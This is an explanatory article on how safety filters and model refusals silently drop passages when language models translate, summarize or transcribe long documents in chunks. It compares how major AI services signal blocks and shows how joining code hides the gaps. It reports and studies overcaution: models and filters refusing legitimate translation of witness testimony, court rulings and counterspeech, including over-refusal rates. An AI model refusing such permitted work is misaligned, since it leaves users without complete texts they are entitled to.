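# Silent omissions in AI translation, summarization and transcription of long documents when safety measures block passages

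## Long documents, language models and the safety measures that interrupt them

Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also translate, summarize and transcribe long documents. The companies that run these models add safety measures meant to prevent harmful output. Sometimes such a measure removes one passage from a document and leaves the rest. If nothing in the output indicates that source content is missing, the gap is a silent omission.

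In an invented case, a lawyer receives a nine-page witness statement in Turkish, which she cannot read, and runs it through translation software built on a language model. The English reads smoothly. In one paragraph the witness opens the door to a former colleague, and in the next a neighbour is driving her to hospital. The Turkish has a paragraph in between that describes the assault, but a safety filter blocked it and the software went on to the next piece of text without marking the gap. The lawyer therefore notes, wrongly, that the witness gives no account of the attack.

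Courts already use language models on such material. At the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, clerks and magistrates draft translations and short summaries with small models that run on the court's own machines. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports that criminal cases routinely set off refusals and unrequested warnings. The court's staff have a fair chance of noticing a lost paragraph because they know the languages they translate between, while the lawyer in the invented case has almost no chance.

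### Why a transformation has to be complete

Translating a statement is a transformation task, as is any other job that turns a text the user supplies into a new form, such as a summary or transcript. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, also includes paraphrasing, classifying, formatting and correcting grammar in this category. OpenAI asks its models to do these tasks even with much of the content they would not write on request. It argues that a user who already has a text gains little extra power to do harm from a new version of it.

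A refusal in a chat is easy to notice, and the person can ask elsewhere. In a transformation task, the source determines what the output should contain, but readers often cannot check this because they cannot read the original, as with a translation, or have not read it, as with a summary. Tekgürler (2025), in *LLMs for Translation*, makes the same distinction between translation and chat after using Google's Gemini to translate an Ottoman prisoner of war's memoir, completed in 1724. Tekgürler argues that mistakes in a translation stand out, while refusals can go unnoticed when code skips to the next sentence after an error. An earlier standard ruled out such gaps. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a large multilingual translation project, held that a reliable system should translate any source adequately, including toxic language, without adding toxicity.

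Coverage measures completeness as the share of source units, such as sentences or paragraphs, that have a counterpart in the output. A full translation should have coverage close to 100%. A summary leaves out most of its source by design, so low coverage proves little by itself. Evaluators also have to ask whether a passage was left out because it mattered less than the rest or because a safety measure removed it.

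### Cutting, sending and joining

Translation software often splits a long document into chunks, sends each chunk to the model as a separate request, and joins the replies in their original order. *Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (Yu, 2026) describes a working system of this kind. The system extracts the text from a file or web page and divides it into chunks that may hold several paragraphs each. It includes a glossary and the previous finished translation with every request to keep names and terms consistent, and it tracks which chunks are complete.

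Processing a long document in chunks can take hundreds of requests. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) had small open models list the themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived firearm violence. The interviews averaged about 11,500 words. One of their methods limited each chunk to 256 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which produced roughly 250 chunks per interview, and the model could refuse any of them. Zhu and colleagues describe the result as substantial "narrative erasure".

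The alternative is to send the whole document in one request, which gives the model all the context at once. Many current models accept very long inputs but are less good at producing very long outputs. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc2FRC*, note that whole-document translation still tends to repeat phrases and get worse as the text goes on. *Source-primed Multi-turn Conversation Helps Large Language Models Translate Documents* (2025) found that, for the ten longest documents in its test set, single-request translations were clearly shorter than the human reference, a sign of omission. Translating segment by segment reduced the shortfall. *Beyond the Sentence* (2025), a survey of the field, lists untranslated sentences among the main problems of the whole-document method. Output length also has hard limits. In *When Do Agents Help?* (2026), a task that required the model to reproduce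 the full English text of a Pāli scripture used up the 65,536-token output allowance in a single request.

Chunking separates each passage from its context. *Multilingual Contextualization of Large Language Models for Document-Level Machine Translation* (2025) found that including neighbouring text with each chunk improves the translation, but the software must then process the chunks one at a time.

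Splitting a document into chunks reduces ordinary omissions but makes safety omissions harder to notice. When the whole document is processed in one request, a filter that rejects the request leaves the user with nothing, and one that cuts the reply off midway leaves text that obviously stops early. When the document is processed in chunks, the same filter blocks only one chunk, and the text on either side arrives intact. Chunking may also cause some safety omissions, since a chunk that holds only the description of an assault can reach the filter without the heading that identifies it as testimony.

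### Four places where a passage can drop out

A safety intervention is any refusal, block or cut that happens because a system classified content as harmful or forbidden. Some interventions come from a safety filter, a separate classifier that checks the model's input or output and can block it. Others come from the model itself.

An input filter acts before the model generates any text. In an example from *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), Microsoft's Azure service rejected a question about hunting down a human and returned an error code. Because the filter and the model are separate systems, they can interpret the same sentence differently. One sentence in the Ottoman memoir describes a beating, after which the prisoner goes to a blacksmith's workshop for shackles. Gemini's filter flagged it for sexual content, among other things. Tekgürler traces the error to *kerhâne*, which meant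 any workplace in Ottoman Turkish but means a brothel in modern Turkish. With the adjustable safety settings off, Gemini correctly translated the word as "forge".

An output filter works while the model is producing its reply. Many services stream the reply, sending it in fragments as the model produces it, and a classifier can stop the stream partway. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes refusals that arrive before any output and refusals that arrive partway through, and tells developers to discard any text that came before the refusal.

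The third possibility is a model refusal, in which the model itself responds with ordinary text declining all or part of the task. Wuhrmann and colleagues show how three models responded to the same request to summarize a ruling on the abuse of a child. Llama 3.3 declined, Gemma 4 wrote the summary but added a content warning, and Qwen3 wrote it without comment. It can be hard to tell from outside whether the model refused or a fixed filter blocked the text. Tekgürler gave Gemini a test sentence in which a fifteen-year-old girl reports a sexual assault, and Gemini would not translate it even with the adjustable settings off. Tekgürler suspects the cause is deeper settings that users cannot change.

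Finally, the model may omit or soften a passage without any notice in the output. The text reads fluently and contains no refusal, but an assault may have become an "incident" or been left out. This behaviour is hard to measure even when the source is available. Wuhrmann and colleagues tried to score "sanitization" with a panel of three language models as judges, but dropped the measure because the judges could not score it consistently.

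Filters on the input and on the output normally leave a trace that software can read. It is either an error code or a stop reason, the field in a service's reply that says why the output ended (some services call it the finish reason). Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* has a dedicated value for refusals by its safety classifiers, and such a refusal comes back as a successful response, so software that watches only for errors will miss it. A model refusal usually leaves nothing but its wording, and Yu warns that an implicit refusal can resemble ordinary text. Quiet omission leaves no trace in the reply at all. To find it, someone has to compare output and source through text alignment, which means matching each sentence or paragraph of a source to its counterpart in the output. (The term has nothing to do with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.)

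### Using harmful words and reporting them

Witness statements, court rulings and war memoirs set off filters that confuse using words with mentioning them, a distinction from the philosophy of language. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with two sentences: "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. Quoting what someone else said is also mention. A man who threatens to kill a woman uses the words of the threat, and she mentions most of the same words when she repeats it to the police.

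Gligorić and colleagues tested whether models could tell use from mention in replies that quote hate speech or misinformation to rebut it. GPT-4, the best of the models they tried, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. These mistakes carried over into moderation. GPT-4 flagged as harmful about 16% of the harmless replies it had misclassified, compared with under 5% of those it had classified correctly. The models are now several generations old, so these figures don't show current error rates. A safety filter could still make the same mistake, because it can be a much simpler system than the model it guards.

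Vocabulary is part of the explanation. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three safety classifiers with four filters like those developers use to clean training data, and found that the classifiers' results correlate with those of a list of forbidden words. A system that relies on such words will tend to flag the victim's account along with the threat. But word lists do not explain everything. Among 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters flagged, the classifiers still labeled between 3,921 and 10,800 unsafe (roughly 1.5% to 4%), often over privacy or intellectual property.

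Tekgürler calls it debatable whether a translation uses words or mentions them, but thinks it is at least close to mention, since the translator passes on what somebody else said. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) classes it as an error when a model refuses to translate into French a question about making chlorine gas at home. That seems right for a question, but less obviously right for a working recipe, which is just as usable when quoted. The distinction between use and mention therefore gives a filter little help with recipes, and helps most with threats, slurs and accounts of violence, where the harm depends on who is speaking and why.

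Filters and refusals can also block work meant to protect people. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) used language models to translate posts from many languages into English so that a classifier could look for toxic ones, and found that safety-tuned models refused to translate some of the posts the classifier needed to check. By contrast, DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that censors its answers to direct questions on politically sensitive subjects, showed no sign of censorship when *R1dacted* (2025) had it summarize and translate 1,965 articles and 55 Wikipedia pages on such subjects. Asking the model to process a text was apparently enough to avoid the restriction, at least for that model and that kind of content.

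### Gaps with other causes

A paragraph may be missing for reasons other than a safety measure. The reply may have reached its length limit or filled the model's context window, the most text the model can handle at once. The connection may have dropped, as in Yu's example of a reply that ends after two complete paragraphs and half a sentence. A service may also block text for copyright reasons rather than safety reasons. OpenAI tells its models to assume that users have the right to supply the texts they want transformed, but it may still take separate measures at the service level, such as responding to reports of unauthorized content.

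Models also omit text by mistake. In one incident that Yu recounts, a model received a chunk of 30 paragraphs and returned a single fluent one. The software counted any non-empty reply as a success, so the saved translation had 600 paragraphs where the source had 629. Yu treats this as a failure of coverage, separate from filtering, but a reader would have seen the same kind of gap that a filter leaves. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) kept its test documents to about 2,000 words partly because even strong models leave out significant content when they translate very long texts. Some gaps are hard to diagnose. One sentence from the German version of the Ottoman memoir came back empty on both of Tekgürler's attempts, with no safety flag.

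The remedy depends on the cause. After a dropped connection the software can send the chunk again, and after a length limit it can send a smaller one. Resending a blocked request is less likely to work, although Wuhrmann and colleagues found that refusals are partly random, so a second try sometimes succeeds. The software can instead send the blocked request to a second model, called a fallback model. The finished document then contains the work of two systems, and a provenance label records which one produced a given passage. If no system delivers the passage, the software can insert a gap marker, a visible note at the place of the omission. In the invented case, the lawyer would have known to find an interpreter if a bracketed line had appeared between the passages about the front door and the drive to hospital.

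## What an AI service sends back when it blocks a passage

Software that translates a document chunk by chunk can detect a blocked passage only from the service's replies. Each reply has a three-digit status code. A code of 200 means success, codes in the 400s mean the service rejected the request, and codes in the 500s mean the service itself failed. A successful reply also contains the text, the stop reason and a count of the tokens used. Some of the main services report a safety block as an error, and others report it as a success with little or no text.

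### Anthropic's refusals count as successes

When a safety filter stops a request to Claude, the reply has status code 200. In Anthropic's sample, the list that should hold the text is empty, the stop reason is "refusal", and the usage count shows 412 tokens read and none written. Another field gives the policy category and a sentence of explanation. The named categories cover cyberattacks, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, with "general_harms" for the rest of the usage policy. A description of an assault would presumably fall under "general_harms", though the category can be empty.

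Anthropic charges for a refusal that arrives before any output only in categories where it measures few false positives. It does not charge for these refusals in "cyber" or "general_harms". This suggests that false positives are more common in "general_harms", the category most likely to block testimony, than in the categories Anthropic charges for.

Software has to check the stop reason because the other signs of a refusal are unreliable. Anthropic warns that the wording of the explanation can change, and AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)*, which covers Claude on Amazon's cloud, shows a different sentence for the same cyber category. An empty reply isn't always a refusal, since Claude sometimes returns one with "end_turn", the stop reason for a normal finish. A refused reply may also contain text written before the filter stopped it, such as the word "Hello" in the sample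 in Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. Anthropic notes that the stop reason comes near the end of a streamed reply, so the partial text may already be on the reader's screen by then.

A model refusal has no stop reason of its own. Anthropic lists it as a standard text response, so the stop reason is presumably "end_turn", the same as for a good translation. Only requests that fail Anthropic's input or copyright checks return an error code (400).

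Developers with many chunks can also submit them as a batch and collect the results later. The batch results list a refused item as "succeeded", and the refusal appears only in that item's stop reason.

Monitoring that counts only errors therefore misses filter refusals, refused batch items and model refusals. Engineers usually build such monitoring to detect outages, so it counts status codes in the 400s and 500s. A refusal produces no such code, because the request was valid and the service answered it. If a filter blocked every tenth chunk of a document, the error rate would still be zero. Anthropic advises developers to log every refusal and every reply that a fallback model supplied, and to set an alert on the difference between the two counts. This would catch filter refusals that no fallback model answered, but it would miss model refusals because no field in the response marks them.

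One refusal can also lead to others. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the refused turn before continuing a conversation, because otherwise the refusals will keep happening. When software sends chunks of a document as successive turns of one conversation, a blocked paragraph left in the history may cause the filter to refuse the harmless paragraphs that follow.

### Azure treats prompts and outputs differently

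Microsoft's Azure service, which hosts OpenAI's models among others, checks both the prompt and the model's output. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a blocked prompt produces an error with status code 400, while a blocked output produces status code 200 and the stop reason "content_filter". Without streaming, a blocked reply normally contains no text, but in rare cases a longer reply includes part of the output. Because a translation repeats the content of its source, the filter can block the same passage in either the prompt or the output, but error monitoring would detect only a blocked prompt.

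The error for a blocked prompt can include the filter's rating for each category of harm. A sample in Microsoft's *Content filtering*, an older version of the documentation, shows a prompt rated "high" for hate and self-harm, "medium" for violence and "safe" for sexual content. According to another sample there, the filter blocks content rated medium or high and allows content rated low.

Microsoft's definitions give a low rating to personal accounts of violence told without violent intent and to accounts of sexual trauma with some graphic content, but a high rating to detailed descriptions of rape. Testimony that mentions an assault briefly may therefore pass the filter, while testimony with the detail a court needs may be blocked.

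A blocked reply can also look like a model refusal. In *Content filters hitting with no explanation despite being set to annotate only*, LaBossiere (2026) described asking a model on Azure what a particular company does. The reply had a stock apology as its text and gave "content_filter" as the reason it was incomplete, but named no category. Software that copied only the text would have put the apology into the document.

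When Azure's filter is down or too slow, a request goes through unfiltered, and the reply includes a note that the filter didn't run. The same chunk could therefore pass during an outage and be blocked the next morning, which would make the gap hard to reproduce.

### Text that appears before the filter has checked it

Microsoft's *Content streaming* compares two ways Azure can filter a streamed reply. In the default mode, the service holds back a stretch of output, checks it, and releases it only if it passes, so the text arrives in bursts. In the asynchronous mode, the service sends each token immediately and runs the filter in parallel. The text arrives quickly and smoothly, but the warning about a forbidden passage comes late. Microsoft guarantees the warning within about 1,000 characters of the passage, or roughly 150 to 200 English words.

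By then the reader may have seen the forbidden passage and much of the next paragraph. Microsoft recommends that the developer's software remove text it has already displayed. If it does, someone who opens the finished file later would see no sign that the text was ever there.

Removing the right text is difficult. In Microsoft's sample, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the service streams them until the filter identifies them as protected material. A safety block works the same way as this copyright block. The warning covers characters 65 to 1,056, counted from the start of the prompt. If that range contained one forbidden sentence, deleting the whole range would also remove the harmless sentences. If the software deleted nothing, the forbidden sentence would remain and the rest of the chunk would still be missing, because the stream stops at the warning.

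In Microsoft's sample of a reply that passes the filter, the last moderation result arrives after the message with the stop reason "stop". Software that stops reading at that message could miss a warning that comes after it.

### Transcription escapes the filter only at first

Azure offers Whisper, a speech-to-text model, alongside language models. The current overview in Microsoft's documentation excludes "audio models such as Whisper" from Azure's filter, and versions from 2024 and 2025 also excluded Whisper. According to this documentation, the filter should never remove a passage from a Whisper transcript.

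One complaint seems to contradict this. *Azure OpenAI* (Müller, 2025), a post on Microsoft's help forum, describes a documentation tool for psychologists and psychiatrists. The filter blocked routine clinical phrases such as "no self-injury intentions", and Müller listed transcribing therapy sessions among the tasks it prevented, but didn't name the transcription model. A volunteer moderator replied that Whisper and Azure's separate speech service are not moderated, and suggested transcribing with one of them and having a clinician review the text before it goes to a GPT model.

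The exemption probably holds, but it covers only the initial transcription. Many transcription tools then pass the raw transcript to a language model that adds punctuation, corrects errors or writes a clinical note, and the filter applies at that step. A Microsoft moderator proposed sending the language model only "redacted or clinician-approved sections". That might avoid the block, but the finished note could still lack the passage about suicide risk because someone removed it beforehand.

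### Google's two formats for Gemini

Google has two formats for replies from Gemini, and they report blocks in nearly opposite ways. In the older format, a block produces a regular reply with parts missing. Google's *Process blocked responses* explains that if the prompt is blocked, the reply gives a reason for the block and contains no answer. If the filter blocks the model's output instead, the reply contains an answer with a stop reason but no content. Google's *Safety and content filters* adds that the filter clears any text the model had written. In Google's sample code, a program that reads the text then gets "None", the programming language's value for nothing.

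The older format has several stop reasons for blocked output. "SAFETY" comes from the filters that developers can adjust, and "PROHIBITED_CONTENT" from a fixed filter aimed mainly at child sexual abuse material. Another fixed filter stops output that contains sensitive personal information, so it could block parts of witness statements. "RECITATION" marks output that may repeat existing sources and isn't a safety block. Google mentions unsupported languages in its description of "OTHER", the catch-all, so the code alone may not show whether a passage is missing for safety reasons.

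In the newer format, described in Google's *Safety settings*, the whole request fails with status code 400 if a filter blocks the input or output. The error code is usually "safety", and the reply contains none of the blocked text. A background job gets the status "failed", and a stream delivers an error message. This is the easiest of the main formats to monitor because ordinary error counts include every filter block, but the error helps only if the software stops or records it.

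The adjustable filters are off by default in Gemini 2.5 and later models, but the protections against core harms, such as child endangerment, always apply. These always-on protections are consistent with Tekgürler's suspicion about deeper settings.

### OpenAI gives refusals a place of their own

OpenAI's own service also has two formats. In the older one, Chat Completions, OpenAI gives the stop reason "content_filter" when it has left out content because of its filters. In the newer one, Responses, OpenAI marks such a reply "incomplete" and gives "content_filter" as the reason. A reply that reached its length limit is also "incomplete", so software has to check the reason to know whether sending a smaller chunk is likely to help.

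In the Responses format, a model refusal has its own type, separate from ordinary text, and contains the model's explanation. Software can therefore find refusals without searching for phrases like "I can't help with that". Anthropic's format has nothing comparable for model refusals. The separate type works only when the service recognizes the refusal. If a model translates nine paragraphs and declines the tenth in a short aside, the service might still return all of it as ordinary text.

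OpenAI runs further checks on some requests. A check can delay the start of a stream, and OpenAI stops a request that fails before any text appears. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a response may take longer than usual or the product may not return the content. For cybersecurity requests, the service can return an error with the code "cyber_policy". But customers whose data OpenAI agrees not to retain may get this error partway through a stream, after some text has arrived, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*.

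Some of these measures respond to a customer's requests over time. OpenAI can suspend a user or a whole organization after repeated high-risk requests. A long report on malware, sent for translation in hundreds of chunks, could conceivably trigger a suspension halfway through. Every later chunk would then fail, whatever it contained, and the translation would be missing its second half.

### When a second model takes over

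Anthropic's server-side fallback, currently in beta, can fill a gap before the developer's software receives the reply. It passes a refused request to a second Claude model within the same call. The developer can let Anthropic choose the second model based on the category of the refusal, or name up to three models to try in order. Only a filter refusal triggers the switch, so a model refusal written as ordinary text goes through unchanged. If the second model is overloaded, the service returns the original refusal, so gaps that fallback normally fills could reappear during busy periods.

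If the filter interrupts a streamed reply, the second model receives the text written so far and continues from there. A translated paragraph can therefore come from two models, with the switch in the middle of a sentence. If the reply isn't streamed, the service discards the partial text and the second model starts from the beginning. According to AWS, developers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud and set up the retry themselves can do either.

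The reply records the switch in up to three places. A field names the model that produced the answer. A separate content block, placed where the models switch, names both models and the category of the refusal. The usage record lists every attempt. These records are separate from the translated text, so software that saves only the text loses them, and any provenance label has to be based on them.

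Some of the traces are incomplete. The model field is sent at the start of a stream, so after an interruption in the middle it still shows the model that refused. For about an hour after a fallback model takes over a conversation, Anthropic also sends later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model. Those replies have no block marking a switch, because no model refused. If the software sends a document as one long conversation, a refusal in chunk 5 could mean that the fallback model translates chunks 6 to 40, and only the model field and the usage record would show it.

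### A batch of 40 chunks with one refusal

Suppose the lawyer's software splits the nine-page Turkish statement into 40 chunks of about a paragraph each and sends them to Claude as a batch. Chunk 23 describes the assault, and the filter blocks it before Claude writes anything.

The batch results list 40 items as succeeded and none as failed. The stop reason is "end_turn" for 39 of them and "refusal" for item 23, which has an empty list where its text should be. Although every figure in the status report is correct, the file contains only 39 paragraphs once the software joins the texts in order. It skips from the witness opening the door to the drive to hospital.

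If the model itself had refused, all 40 stop reasons would presumably be "end_turn", and the 23rd paragraph would be an English sentence declining to translate, which the lawyer would probably notice. Server-side fallback would not have helped in either case, because Anthropic's service returns an error for any batch item that includes it. The developer has to collect the refused items and send them to another model.

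OpenAI's batch reports could have the same problem. They list how many requests were completed, how many failed and the total, but they don't count filtered replies separately. A filtered reply that comes back without an error would presumably count as completed. A developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *Batch API shows “2000 completed, 0 failed”*, describes a related fault. Some requests returned a meaningless status code of 0, but the summary still reported no failures. The cause was unknown and probably had nothing to do with safety, but anyone who read only the summary would have thought the job was complete.

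### The replies compared

In this table, "regular reply" means that the company documents a reply without an error but doesn't state its status code.

| Service | Type of block | Status code | Stop reason or error code | Text returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Filter refusal | 200 | "refusal" | None, or partial text |
| Anthropic, batch | Filter refusal | Item listed as "succeeded" | "refusal" | None, or partial text |
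| Anthropic | Model refusal | 200 | Presumably "end_turn" | The refusal, as ordinary text |
| Azure | Blocked prompt | 400 | Error "content_filter" | None |
| Azure, no streaming | Blocked output | 200 | "content_filter" | Usually none, rarely partial text |
| Azure, default streaming | Blocked output | 200 | "content_filter" | Checked text from before the block |
| Azure, asynchronous streaming | Blocked output | 200 | "content_filter" | May include the blocked passage and up to about 1,000 characters more |
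| Gemini, older format | Blocked prompt | Regular reply | No stop reason; a separate field gives the reason | None |
| Gemini, older format | Blocked output | Regular reply | "SAFETY", "PROHIBITED_CONTENT" or similar | None |
| Gemini, newer format | Blocked prompt or output | 400 | Error "safety" or similar | None of the blocked text |
| OpenAI | Filtered output | Regular reply | "content_filter" | Incomplete |
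| OpenAI, Responses format | Model refusal | Regular reply | No special stop reason; content of type "refusal" | The model's explanation, kept apart from ordinary text |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity block | Error, code not stated | Error "cyber_policy" | None, or text sent before the error |

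## How software joins the pieces and hides the gap

A blocked chunk becomes a silent omission when the software that called the service carries on without it. At its simplest, that software is a short loop. The comments in this pseudocode mark the lines where a blocked passage can drop out.

```
pieces = []

for chunk in split(document):
    try:
        reply = ask_model("Translate into English:", chunk)
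    except ServiceError:
        continue               # GAP: skips the error, and the chunk with it

    text = reply.text or ""    # GAP: turns a blocked reply into an empty string
                               # GAP: never reads reply.stop_reason
    pieces.append(text)
    mark_complete(chunk)       # GAP: counts half a reply as a whole one

save(join(pieces))
```

The `continue` line matters when a service reports a block as an error, as Azure does for prompts and Gemini does in its newer format. Developers have a good reason to include it, because one dropped connection shouldn't ruin a job of 250 chunks. But the loop handles a safety block the same way as a dropped connection, and it keeps no list of the chunks it skipped.

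Other services report a block as a success with no text. Claude Fable 5.1 did this for refused requests in *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of watermark claims. In Gemini's older format the text is `None`, and a Python program crashes if it tries to join `None` to other text. Adding `or ""` prevents the crash by substituting an empty string, but it also removes the only sign of trouble. The code in *Gemini 3.5 Flash API returns empty output file for specific stage2_chunk requests*, a post on Google's developer forum, uses this expression, though it also logs the stop reason. In *Gemini API Empty Response Bug Report*, another developer's loop skipped streamed fragments that contained no text and ended with an empty string for five files.

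An empty result for a whole file is hard to miss, but an empty string between two full paragraphs leaves at most an extra blank line, which a web page normally won't display.

Software that notices an empty reply may still get the cause wrong. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the programs that run AI agents, sets the rule that a program must never present a blocked or refused reply as an answer. Yet on one route, the study's own program reported a refusal as an empty response and asked the model again.

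The stop reason would often settle the question, but many programs never read it. Pan, in *The Finish Reason Your Code Never Inspects*, attributes this to tutorials that use the text and ignore the field beside it. Pan also notes that truncation is easier to catch in structured data than in prose. Structured data that stops early is malformed and causes an error, but most translations are prose, which can stop early without causing one.

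wdoc, an open-source summarizer, does read the field. If the stop reason for any chunk is something other than "stop", the program halts with an error. This prevents silent gaps from filters that report a distinct stop reason, but a single blocked chunk then costs the user the whole summary, so it is easy to see why other developers prefer to skip. The check also misses model refusals, which usually end with the normal stop reason. wdoc formats every line of a reply as a bullet point, so a sentence declining to summarize a passage would become one more item in the summary.

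The last marked line saves a partial reply as if it were complete. The bug report *[runtime] Provider safety-filtered LLM responses can still trigger tool execution loops* (2026) describes this happening in DeerFlow, ByteDance's open-source agent software. A user had asked for a digest of the week's political and economic news. The model searched the web and began writing a report, but a content filter cut it off mid-sentence in a passage about Donald Trump's visit to China. The reply included an instruction to save the file, and DeerFlow carried it out because it checked only for instructions and ignored the stop reason. It saved nearly the same truncated report repeatedly until the user cancelled the job. If the filter had cut the text at the end of a section, the file would have looked finished.

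### A document that lost 29 paragraphs

The translation system in Yu's report, which saved 600 paragraphs for a 629-paragraph source, had more safeguards than the loop above. It checked that each reply contained text, didn't repeat the model's instructions, and wasn't still largely in the source language. The single paragraph that came back for a chunk of 30 passed all these checks because they covered only the text that was present.

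Someone evidently saw a problem and retried the chunk by hand several times. But the code running in the user's browser accepted any reply that contained text, so it marked every retry complete.

The chunk had 30 paragraphs and only one came back, which accounts for the full shortfall of 29, so the rest of the document was presumably intact. By paragraph count, coverage was about 95% for the whole document and about 3% for the chunk. A check on overall coverage with a threshold of, say, 90% would have passed the document.

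Nothing in the account suggests that a safety filter was involved, but the same software would have accepted a reply in which the model had declined 29 paragraphs and translated only the thirtieth. Yu then added a check that compares paragraph counts and text lengths. The system also stopped resuming from such incomplete replies, because the one translated paragraph might come from anywhere in the chunk. If it was the last paragraph, the software could treat it as the first and continue from there.

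### Resuming in the wrong place

An earlier version of Yu's system had already made a mistake of this kind. When a stream broke off partway through a chunk, the software kept the complete sentences it had received and requested a translation of the rest. It first had to work out how much of the source those sentences covered. Without a finished paragraph to go by, it could match a sentence to the wrong part of the source. The translation then skipped a source sentence but still looked continuous.

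Software can make this mistake by counting sentences. Suppose the model translates the first Turkish sentence of a statement as two English ones, and then the stream stops. Software that counts two finished English sentences will resume at the third Turkish sentence, so the translation will omit the second.

An output filter that stops a stream causes this kind of interruption, so a safety block can remove a harmless sentence along with the forbidden one. Yu now keeps loose sentences only when they follow a finished paragraph, and never after a content filter interrupts the stream.

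Other software has matched texts by position with similar results. In *When Do Agents Help?*, an AI agent pairing a Pāli discourse with its English translation put the English for 63 consecutive segments one place out. A second model found the error on review. The June changelog of a translation tool at newzone.top (2026) records a fix for subtitles. When the markers in a batch of lines went missing, the tool used to guess by position, which shifted the translations. Anyone who compares source and translation line by line can see such a shift, but Yu's reader had only the joined translation, in which the sentences on either side of the gap followed each other.

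### Summaries built from summaries

Summarization hides gaps better than translation or transcription does. LangChain's *How to summarize text through parallelization*, a guide to a widely used programming library, shows a common method for long texts. Its sample program splits a blog post about AI agents into 14 chunks of about 1,000 tokens each and asks Gemini to summarize each one concisely. If the summaries together exceed 1,000 tokens, the program merges them in groups and repeats this until they fit. It then asks Gemini to combine them into one summary of the main themes.

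Suppose a filter blocked the ninth chunk. The sample program keeps only the text of each reply, so the ninth summary would presumably be an empty string, and no later step checks for empty summaries. The progress log would still show 14 finished summaries. The final request would contain material from only 13 chunks, with nothing to indicate that one was missing.

The finished summary would show no sign of the gap, because the model rewrites everything it receives as new text. A translation of the Turkish witness statement jumps from the front door to the drive to hospital, and an attentive reader might wonder why. But a summary could report that a former colleague visited the witness and that a neighbour later drove her to hospital. Summaries routinely skip between events, so that sentence would raise no suspicion.

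A summary also has no expected length. The output in LangChain's example lists eight themes but not the parts of the post they came from. A summary based on 13 chunks would probably be about as long, and might differ only by omitting one theme.

Each round of merging can remove signs of an omission that survived the previous round. wdoc labels the parts of a first summary "Chunk 1/14", "Chunk 2/14" and so on, which would show the reader where an empty part belonged. If the user wants a shorter version, wdoc deletes the labels before it summarizes the summary. It also deletes any line without letters, so if a model marked an omission with "[...]" on its own line, the mark would be missing even from the first summary.

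From the second round on, the merging model normally receives only summaries, not the source. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) proposes adding source passages at each level, either alongside the summaries or in place of them. This might not recover a blocked chunk, because the software selects passages for later rounds from those it found in the first round, when the blocked chunk may have produced nothing.

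Fact-checking the finished summary doesn't reveal the gap either. Common automatic checks mainly test whether the source supports the summary's claims. As *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) points out, an omitted fact leaves no text in the summary to verify. A summary that covers 13 of 14 chunks could therefore get a perfect score.

### Paragraph counts, timestamps and page numbers

Software can compare a translation with its source by counting paragraphs, since a chunk of 30 should come back as roughly 30. Sentence counts are less reliable, because translators split and merge sentences. In *DocHPLT*, O'Brien, Malik and colleagues (2025) collected 124 million pairs of matching web documents, each pairing English with one of 50 other languages. They scored each pair by dividing the number of matched sentence pairs by the number of sentences in the longer document. The average was only about 0.15 for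 Marathi and 0.45 for Afrikaans. Some of these pairs may not be translations, and web pages often differ for reasons unrelated to translation. But O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a score of exactly 1 could indicate machine translation done sentence by sentence, which shows that a perfect match is unusual in ordinary documents.

Subtitles have a stricter structure because each line has its own time slot. ByteByteGo's *How Vimeo Implemented AI-Powered Subtitles* describes a model that translated four lines of English filler into one Japanese sentence, leaving three slots blank while the speaker kept talking. *Translation Result Has Blank Lines or Is Missing Many Lines*, a help page for the subtitle tool pyvideotrans, explains that blank lines appear when the translation service returns fewer lines than it received. Neither case involved a safety filter, but a blocked line would leave the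 same blank. Viewers would notice the gap but couldn't tell whether a filter or Japanese grammar had caused it.

Timestamps can expose a gap in a transcript. If one paragraph of a court hearing ends at 14 minutes and the next begins at 19, the reader can listen to the missing five minutes in the recording. Page numbers can also expose a gap, as when the transcript of a scanned file jumps from page 6 to page 8. But if the software strips out timestamps and page numbers to make the text easier to read, it removes this evidence too. Even when they are kept, they are too coarse to reveal one missing sentence in a long paragraph.

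Page numbers can help readers spot omissions even in summaries. When wdoc has the page number for a chunk, it adds that number to any main bullet point that lacks one. If the references in a summary skip several pages, the reader can check those pages in the original, though the summarizer may have left them out because they contained little worth including.

### Large chunks and small chunks

When a filter rejects a request, everything in that request is lost, including the harmless text around the passage that triggered it. Potash (2026), in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, encountered this when testing six models on a guessing game. The largest version put the opening paragraphs of 1,024 Wikipedia articles into a single prompt of about 126,000 tokens. The Chinese company Moonshot rejected three of the paragraphs, which were about Taiwan's navy, a purged Chinese intellectual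 and a detained Hong Kong activist. Another Chinese provider, Z.ai, rejected only the last of these. To find the rejected paragraphs, Potash had to repeatedly halve the text and resubmit it.

The table shows how much of that text could be lost along with three blocked paragraphs at different chunk sizes. It assumes that the same paragraphs trigger the filter regardless of the text around them.

| Paragraphs per request | Requests needed | Most paragraphs lost |
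|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 |
| 128 | 8 | 384 |
| 16 | 64 | 48 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 3 |

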